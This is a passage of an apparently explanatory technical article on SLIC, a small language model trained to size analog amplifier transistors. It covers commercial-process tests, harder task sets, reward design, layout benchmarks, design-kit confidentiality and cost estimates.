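The researchers again kept the PTM targets and did no further training. They ran the simulations in Cadence's Spectre instead of ngspice. The table gives the percentage of tasks that SLIC-Random solved within eight turns.

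| Tasks | PTM 65 nm | TSMC 65 nm |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 86.9 | 55.8 |
| Held-out | 70.6 | 49.9 |

SLIC-Random lost 31 points on the training topologies and 21 on the held-out ones. Although the two processes have the same node label, SLIC-Random lost far more points when switching between them than SLIC-Softmax did when switching between any PTM nodes.

The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored about the same with the TSMC kit as with PTM. Xu and colleagues found that the tasks it solved were mostly ones where the starting design needed only small adjustments. With the TSMC kit, SLIC-Random led it by about 29 points on both sets of tasks, compared with 61 points in-distribution and 51 on held-out topologies with PTM. The benefit of reinforcement learning was therefore roughly half as large in the commercial process.

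Familiarity with a circuit also helped much less with the TSMC kit. SLIC-Random scored 16 points higher on the training topologies than on the held-out ones with PTM, but only 6 points higher with the TSMC kit. Some of what it learned about the training circuits may have been specific to PTM's transistors.

### Targets that may be out of reach

The drop may also have occurred because some tasks became harder, or even impossible. The researchers had chosen the targets to match what each circuit could do with PTM models. A foundry's models include effects that PTM simplifies, so the same circuit may be unable to reach the same combination of gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin.

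The one-transistor amplifier from the beginning shows how this can happen. Its gain multiplied by its bandwidth is

gain × bandwidth = g / (2π · C)

which came to about 240 megahertz at a power of 120 microwatts. Suppose that design sets the targets: a gain of 30, a bandwidth of 8 megahertz and at most 120 microwatts. If another foundry's transistors provide 25 per cent less transconductance at the same current, the product falls to about 180 megahertz. A gain of 30 then leaves a bandwidth of only 6 megahertz. Changing the output resistance just trades gain for bandwidth, and more current would break the power limit. Unless different sizes can recover the lost transconductance, no design can meet all three targets, and the 5 per cent tolerance doesn't quite cover the difference.

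Changes of this size are plausible. *ReLay* (2026), a paper on moving analog layouts between open process design kits, compared 77 circuits before and after a move that kept every device at its original size. Redrawing the layout changed the circuits' outputs by a median of 3.9 per cent, and switching to different transistors changed them by nearly ten times as much. SLIC can resize the transistors to compensate, but only if the new process allows a design that meets the old targets.

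The TSMC kit also has narrower size limits. Transistors must be at least 60 nanometres long and 120 wide, compared with 45 for both under PTM, and their maximum length is 20 micrometres instead of 100. These limits rule out some designs, but perhaps few good ones. The folded-cascode amplifier started with some widths below 120 nanometres, but all the transistors in the core of its final design were within TSMC's limits.

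It is therefore unclear how much of the drop is due to the model. If a fifth of the in-distribution tasks were impossible in the TSMC process, for example, SLIC-Random's 55.8 per cent would be 70 per cent of the possible ones. However, the tests at other PTM nodes reused the same targets without a large drop. The researchers could run a long numerical search on each task to find out which targets the TSMC process can meet, or set new targets from designs simulated with the TSMC kit.

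### The missing comparison with hosted models

Xu and colleagues report no TSMC results for GPT-6-Astra or the hosted version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, probably because of confidentiality. Michigan State University, for example, typically receives process design kits from TSMC and other suppliers under a non-disclosure agreement or a purchase order.

So only tests on public transistor models support the claim that SLIC rivals frontier models. Astra led SLIC-Random by about 16 points on the held-out PTM tasks, and that lead could be larger or smaller in a commercial process. The researchers could have run DeepSeek's open weights on their own hardware, but an easier option would be SKY130, the open process from the AutoSizer benchmark. Its design kit is public, so they could run the same test on hosted models with a real foundry's transistor models.

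The TSMC test also didn't cover the use Xu described to Zewe, in which a company trains a model on its own confidential data. The model scored lower on the commercial process, which it had never seen, but still solved about half of the tasks on unfamiliar circuits. Reinforcement learning with the TSMC kit might recover much of the lost performance, because the model would learn from the same transistors it had to size.

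### The harder task set

For the third test, the researchers returned to PTM at 65 nanometres and kept the same 41 topologies and size limits, but made the tasks harder. Only about half of the new tasks start from a valid circuit, compared with about 70 per cent in the standard set. The researchers chose each valid starting circuit to perform poorly on a specification they had picked as the hard one.

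They measured the difficulty by sampling designs and counting how many met all four targets. On held-out topologies, the share was 2.3 to 3.4 per cent in the standard set and 0.18 to 0.40 per cent in the hard set. If every task had the same chance of success, sampling eight designs this way, one for each turn, would solve 17 to 24 per cent of the standard tasks but only 1 to 3 per cent of the hard ones. The fine-tuned model solved about the same share of the standard tasks on held-out topologies.

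The table gives the percentage of hard tasks solved within eight turns, on 420 in-distribution and 240 held-out tasks.

| Model | Training tasks | In-distribution | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC-Greedy | Standard | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| SLIC-Softmax | Standard | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| SLIC-Random | Standard | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| SLIC-Random with dynamic filtering | Standard | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| SLIC-Random, nine billion parameters | Standard | 62.5 | 58.1 |
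| SLIC-Random | Hard | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| SLIC-Random, gain first | Hard | 63.5 | 56.5 |

Compared with the standard tasks, SLIC-Random's scores fell by 29 points in-distribution and 17 points on held-out topologies. These are large drops, but SLIC-Random still solved more than half of the tasks even though sampled designs became roughly ten times less likely to succeed, so luck can explain very little of its performance.

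SLIC-Random solved tasks that started from an invalid circuit about as often as those that started from a valid one. In-distribution, it solved 59.5 per cent of the invalid-start tasks and 56.2 per cent of the valid-start tasks. On held-out topologies, the rates were 53.5 and 54.2 per cent respectively. The selection process tended to give the invalid-start tasks less demanding targets, so these results don't show that broken circuits are easy to repair.

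### Putting gain first

Training on the hard tasks made almost no difference by itself. In-distribution, the model scored 58.0 per cent, compared with 57.9 after standard training, and on held-out topologies it scored slightly lower.

The stricter reward, which gives no credit for the other targets until the gain is within 5 per cent of its target, did help. Suppose a task requires a gain of 60 dB and there are two candidate designs. The first has a gain of 40 dB and meets the other three targets. The second has a gain of 55 dB and meets the power and phase-margin targets, but has only half the required bandwidth. The usual reward gives the first design 0.92 and the second 0.85, so training favours the first, even though its gain is 20 dB short. Under the stricter reward, only the gain score counts for either design, so they get 0.17 and 0.23, and training favours the second.

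This raised the scores by 5.5 points in-distribution and 6.2 points on held-out topologies compared with training on the same hard tasks without it. The researchers saw no clear benefit on the standard tasks. They suggest that the hard tasks start further below their gain targets, so gain is more often the main obstacle.

The improvement is smaller when measured against the models that trained only on standard tasks. On held-out topologies, the retrained model scored 56.5 per cent, less than three points above the main SLIC-Random model. The version with dynamic filtering reached 59.4 per cent, so retraining with gain first gave the best result only on familiar circuits.

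### Small circuits can be harder

Held-out circuits with more transistors and more values to choose were not consistently harder to size. The smallest is a common-gate amplifier, in which the signal enters at the transistor's source while the gate stays at a fixed voltage. SLIC-Random solved only 15.8 per cent of the standard tasks for this circuit. It solved 85.8 per cent of the tasks for a cascode current-mirror amplifier, which has 40 adjustable values, the most in the benchmark.

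Xu and colleagues attribute this to how far each starting design is from its targets. The common-gate tasks require large increases in bandwidth and large reductions in power, which conflict because more bandwidth usually takes more current. To improve both, the model has to shorten the channels or shrink the transistors without losing too much gain. The current-mirror tasks require smaller changes in bandwidth and power.

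The common-gate amplifier also accounts for at least 12 of the roughly 16 points by which Astra led SLIC-Random on held-out circuits. It is one of the two simple held-out topologies, with 40 tasks each. SLIC-Random averaged 46.7 per cent on the two, so it must have solved about 78 per cent of the tasks on the other one. Astra solved 75 of the 80 tasks. Even if all five of its failures were on the common-gate amplifier, it would have solved 87.5 per cent of that circuit's tasks, so nearly all of them were possible.

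Numerical search also struggled. Bayesian optimization solved only 3.3 per cent of the tasks on the two simple circuits together, compared with 46.0 per cent on the complex ones. Astra evidently handled the common-gate amplifier better than SLIC-Random did, but one circuit is not enough to say whether SLIC has a general weakness with this kind of task.

### Six circuits are too few for correlations

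The researchers also found that, across all six held-out topologies, circuits that required larger bandwidth increases and power reductions tended to have lower success rates on the standard tasks. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the circuits on two measures and is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are exactly reversed. The correlations were between −0.71 and −0.64 for SLIC-Random and SLIC-Softmax.

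Correlations this strong can easily arise by chance when there are only six circuits. A table from the University of Washington shows that with six data points, a correlation must exceed 0.886 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, or 0.829 at the 10 per cent level. If there were no real connection, a correlation of at least 0.71 in either direction would still turn up about one time in seven. The researchers also checked several factors, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a strong correlation by chance.

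Some of the other correlations show the same problem. Circuits with more transistors had higher success rates on both sets of tasks, but it would be odd to conclude that adding transistors makes an amplifier easier to size. The link between large power reductions and failure did not hold on the hard tasks, where large gain increases were correlated with failure instead. That link appeared in all four versions of SLIC that the researchers analysed, but the four results aren't independent, because all of them come from the same six circuits.

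The held-out tasks differ from the training tasks in both topology and targets, especially bandwidth targets. A low score on a held-out circuit could therefore come from the unfamiliar topology, the unfamiliar targets or both.

SLIC-Random's success rate on the cascode current-mirror amplifier fell from 85.8 per cent on the standard tasks to 53.3 per cent on the hard ones, which require a much larger increase in gain. Both sets use the same circuit, with 40 adjustable values, so circuit size can't explain the drop.

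## From a sized amplifier to a finished chip

When SLIC succeeds, it produces a list of transistor sizes that meets four targets in a simulation. For a working chip, an engineer has to choose the topology before sizing. After sizing, the engineer has to check noise and other properties that the targets leave out, make sure the circuit works when conditions vary, draw the layout, and simulate the circuit again with its wiring. Then a foundry makes the chip and the engineer measures it.

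Xu and colleagues list most of this as future work: generating topologies, checking designs under varying conditions, layout, and targets such as noise and offset. They also want to extend the method to voltage regulators and to the amplifiers in radio receivers and transmitters. They do not report fabricating a chip.

In MIT's announcement, Zewe writes that the method could one day help engineers discover new design schemes. But SLIC can't change how components connect, so a new scheme would have to come from another tool or the engineer.

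### Noise, offset and changing conditions

Every transistor adds a small random signal, called noise, which limits how weak an input the amplifier can handle. The amplifier also has a constant error, called offset, because two transistors drawn at the same size never come out of the factory exactly alike. In an input pair, the difference acts like a small unwanted input voltage. With a gain of 1,000 and no feedback, an offset of 2 millivolts would require 2 volts at the output, more than the 1.2-volt supply.

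By a standard rule, the typical offset of a transistor pair is inversely proportional to the square root of the transistors' gate area. In the folded-cascode rollout described earlier, each input transistor was 20.8 micrometres wide and 1 micrometre long after the second turn. The model then shortened them to 0.15 micrometres to get more bandwidth, and made them only slightly wider. This reduced each transistor's gate area from 20.8 to 3.4 square micrometres, which would have made the pair's typical offset about two and a half times larger. Smaller gates also add more low-frequency noise. The design's reward still rose from 0.84 to 1.29, because none of the four targets measures noise or offset.

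Adding a term for circuit noise to the reward looks fairly easy, since circuit simulators can calculate noise directly. Offset takes more work because designers usually estimate it by simulating the same design many times with small random differences between the transistors.

A circuit also has to tolerate variation in manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature (PVT). If the supply drops by 10 per cent, a stack of transistors loses 120 millivolts. That is more than most of the transistors listed for the folded-cascode amplifier need to stay in saturation, so a design with little voltage to spare could stop working.

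Engineers usually test a design at combinations of extreme conditions, called corners. Five process variants, three voltages and three temperatures make 45 combinations. Simulating all of them at every turn would raise an eight-turn rollout from 8 simulations to 360, and the total number of simulations in training would grow by the same factor. Checking only the finished designs would take fewer simulations, but the model would not be trained to repair a design that fails at one corner. The headroom bonus may help some designs work at every corner, but Xu and colleagues did not test how many do.

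### What layout adds

Many layout decisions remain once the sizes are fixed. In *ICLayout-Bench* (2026), a set of layout tasks for AI agents, the agent chooses where to place the transistors, how to route the wires, how many parallel strips to split a wide transistor into, and which neighbouring transistors should share a region of silicon.

Software then checks the result in several steps:

1. **Design-rule checking (DRC)** finds shapes that the factory can't print reliably, such as wires that are too thin or too close together.
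2. **Layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS)** compares the components and connections in the layout with the netlist.
3. **Parasitic extraction** estimates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the drawn wires.
4. **Post-layout simulation** tests the circuit again with these added.

Even a small parasitic effect can make a successfully sized circuit miss its targets. The one-transistor amplifier from the beginning had a bandwidth of 8 megahertz with 1 picofarad at its output. If the wiring adds 0.1 picofarad, the bandwidth drops by 9 per cent, to about 7.2 megahertz. A design that only just met its target would then miss it by more than SLIC's tolerance, and the engineer would have to change the sizes and then the layout.

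SLIC might help with this second round of sizing. It reads simulation results at each turn, and these could come from a simulation that includes the layout. AutoCkt handled layout effects this way, but nobody has yet published the same test for SLIC.

### AI tools for analog layout

Training data for layout is also scarce, because companies seldom share their designs. A team at POSTECH, a university in South Korea, cut six real layout datasets into small patches to get about 320,000 training samples. The researchers hid part of each patch and trained a neural network to fill it in, so nobody had to label the data. They then adapted the network to five tasks, including routing metal wires and placing the contacts that join one layer to another. According to Electronics Online's *Designing smarter circuits with intelligent tools* (2026), 96.6 per cent of the generated layouts passed both DRC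 and LVS, and the network matched conventional approaches with an eighth of the data.

Those two checks show that a factory could make the layout and that its connections are right, but not that the amplifier still meets its specifications. The five jobs also leave out choosing where the transistors go. *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* addresses part of that problem by training a seven-billion-parameter language model to place transistors. The model succeeded on made-up circuits but failed on a real netlist, while a 20-billion-parameter model succeeded on a real one.

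Zhang and colleagues work on another part of the chip, the ring of input and output circuits around its edge. They report that their language-model agent, AMS-IO-Agent, passed DRC and LVS on more than 70 per cent of the tasks in their own benchmark.

In November, NovaSilicon, a chip-design company in Shanghai, released a harder test, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026). It has 40 circuits in the open SKY130 process, including amplifiers, voltage references and oscillators. An agent receives a netlist with fixed sizes and has three hours to produce a layout with open-source design tools. The company tested general-purpose models in 13 configurations and its own system, Novara, with three attempts per circuit. The table gives percentages of attempts. For models with more than one configuration, it shows the one with the most accepted layouts.

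| System | Where it ran | Passed LVS | Passed all post-layout simulations | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | In-house | 100.0 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-6-Astra | Hosted | 98.3 | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Hosted | 91.7 | 80.0 | 62.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | In-house | 69.2 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | In-house | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | In-house | 30.0 | 17.5 | 9.2 |

Across the 13 general-purpose configurations, 91.1 per cent of attempts produced a layout file, but only 21.3 per cent met all the acceptance criteria. Some of Astra's layouts worked electrically but still failed, mostly because of their shape. A long, thin block can pass every simulation but be very hard to fit beside neighbouring blocks.

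Novara led Astra by two attempts out of 120 on a benchmark that Novara's developer built, so the two are best treated as equal. Astra's lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far too large to dismiss in the same way. SLIC easily beat the same DeepSeek model at sizing, and these results are another sign that DeepSeek was a fairly weak baseline for circuit work.

### From specification to layout

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on the whole path from a specification to a physical layout. The benchmark, dated 25 November, has 24 digital tasks and 9 analog ones. In the analog tasks, the agent chooses the topology and component sizes, then produces the layout. Independent software runs functional tests and physical checks, and simulates the circuit with the parasitic effects extracted from its layout.

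Six agents made 396 runs. Of their final submissions, 35.2 per cent qualified on the analog tasks and 25.0 per cent on the digital ones. These figures are consistent with each agent running every task twice, which would mean that 38 of 108 analog submissions qualified. There were only nine analog tasks, so a few easy or hard circuits could change the analog percentage a lot.

The benchmark also scores how efficiently an agent improves its design. An agent scores higher if it finds good designs with little computation, and loses credit if many of the versions it saves along the way fail the checks.

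The failures may be more informative than the percentages. Agents had trouble with how one design stage affects another, and with repairing faults even after diagnosing them. They also lost designs that had worked. SLIC's test can't reveal this last problem because it counts a rollout as solved as soon as any design in it meets the targets, whereas an agent in IC-Atlas must still have the working design when it submits.

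This matters for the multi-agent system that Xu and colleagues hope to build, in which some agents would explore topologies or size blocks and others would verify the design or refine it for layout. They expect that coordinating the agents and keeping a consistent record of the design will be difficult. A good sizing agent would help, but Wong's results suggest that their concern is justified, since many of the failures in IC-Atlas happened between stages.

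### Why design kits stay confidential

A foundry has to tell its customers how its transistors behave so they can design chips, but it prefers to keep that information from competitors. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026), calls the process design kit a foundry's core technology. The foundry shares the kit with chip companies through limited interfaces and keeps the manufacturing recipe to itself. Chip companies have secrets too, because a competitor could copy an analog circuit from its netlist.

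Xu and colleagues say that most companies can't send design kits to outside AI services, but they cite papers on design methods (LEDRO, AnalogCoder and EEsizer) rather than any foundry's licence. The claim is still plausible, since the TL-GRPO researchers' partners imposed a similar restriction. However, individual agreements may differ, and a foundry might well accept a private cloud while forbidding a public service.

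Even without the design kit's files, SLIC's prompt would give the model's provider information about the foundry's transistors, because it contains simulation results for every one of them. For a 20-transistor amplifier, eight turns would provide up to 160 data points, and over thousands of tasks that could be enough to reconstruct much of the transistors' behaviour. A company could send only the four performance figures, but the provider would still see the circuit, and the prompt would no longer show which transistor was in the wrong operating region.

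### Large models behind the company's walls

A company that must protect confidential data can still use a large model if it has enough hardware to run open weights itself. NovaSilicon ran every model except OpenAI's this way in its layout tests. The best open-weight model there, GLM-5.3, had about half as many layouts accepted as Astra, so this choice still means weaker performance. Novara did as well as Astra while running entirely on the company's own cluster, which suggests that a specialized system can make up the difference.

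Suppliers are also adapting. 海外独角兽's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article by a Chinese investment-research outlet, describes ChipAgents, a start-up whose agents mostly handle digital design and verification. A customer can install the product in its own Amazon cloud account, which keeps its designs on infrastructure it controls. In June the start-up released Renoir, a model it made by fine-tuning open weights for chip engineering.

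OpenAI and the design-software company Synopsys announced a joint model, GPT-Synopsys, on 30 September. They plan to train it to operate Synopsys's tools and revise designs based on the results. They also plan to sell the model, the computing and the tool licences as a package. Whether a foundry would let its customers use such a package with its design kits will depend on where the model runs and what it stores.

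SLIC's advantage over these alternatives is its small size. One ordinary computer can hold the model, and several copies could work on different circuits at once without a cluster. For sizing alone, though, it also has to compete with Bayesian optimization and genetic algorithms, which don't require sending data anywhere. A company could also run AutoSizer with an open-weight model, but AutoSizer got its perfect score with a hosted model, and a local one might do worse.

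### Training on a company's own data

Xu and colleagues have not tested the claim that engineers can train a model on their own confidential data. TL-GRPO is better evidence for it, because Li and colleagues trained their model on confidential circuits with foundry transistor models.

A model trained this way may itself become confidential. The KATO researchers' worry about sensitive information in trained policies also applies to a language model's weights. If the weights contained such information, a company could not freely share the model with a contractor or a university, even though the model started from open weights. Public transistor models avoid this problem, which is an advantage of the way Xu and colleagues trained SLIC.

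### Does it run on a laptop?

The model could almost certainly run on a laptop, but Xu and colleagues give no timings. To produce each token, the computer has to read nearly all of the model's 8 gigabytes of parameters from memory, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second would manage about 12 tokens a second at best. At that speed, a response of 2,048 tokens, the maximum allowed in training, would take nearly three minutes. Eight responses of that length would take about 22 minutes, not counting the time to read the prompts and simulate the circuits.

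That is slow for a conversation but acceptable for sizing an amplifier, and most successful rollouts need only about three turns. A 32-turn rollout could take an hour and a half. Storing the parameters with less precision would speed up the model, perhaps fourfold, but might also lower its success rate.

The laptop claim applies only to using the model, which Xu and colleagues trained on data-centre processors. For real work the laptop would also need a simulator and the foundry's design kit, and a company that guards its kit closely may prefer to keep it on a server.

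### Faster and cheaper chips

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zewe reports a measured saving in design time or money. An estimate would depend partly on how much of an engineer's time goes into sizing, and good figures for that are scarce. For digital chips, 海外独角兽 cites a ChipAgents report that verification takes about 60 per cent of engineering time and writing the design takes 25 per cent, but these figures are a poor guide to analog work.

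*LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* puts manual layout at about one hour per transistor, so a 20-transistor amplifier would take about 20 hours. In the GCN-RL Circuit Designer tests, an experienced designer spent six hours sizing a voltage regulator. As a rough estimate, if both figures applied to the same circuit, sizing would take 6 of 26 hours, or 23 per cent. A tool that sized the circuit instantly would then make the two steps together about 1.3 times as fast.

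This estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out topology, corner checks and measurement, which makes sizing look more important than it is. But designers often have to resize a circuit after layout, and a fast tool would save time in every round. It might also let an engineer try five topologies instead of one, which could improve the chip without shortening the project.

Any saving on AI fees would matter most to companies that use these tools heavily. An expert interviewed by 海外独角兽 said that Analog Devices, SLIC's main funder, pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year plus usage fees, and that the usage fees would probably rise from under $5 million to around $20 million. This is one unnamed person's account, and most of that work is probably digital. Still, bills of this size would explain why a company would be interested in small models it can run itself.

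Design errors cost more than tokens. According to the same article, a single one can delay a chip by months and require a new manufacturing run costing ten million dollars or more. Xu and colleagues say that experts should still review these systems' designs and run the standard checks, so a company couldn't simply drop those hours from its budget.

SLIC also doesn't try to reduce the chip's manufacturing cost, which rises with area. Its reward doesn't penalize the space that large transistors take up.
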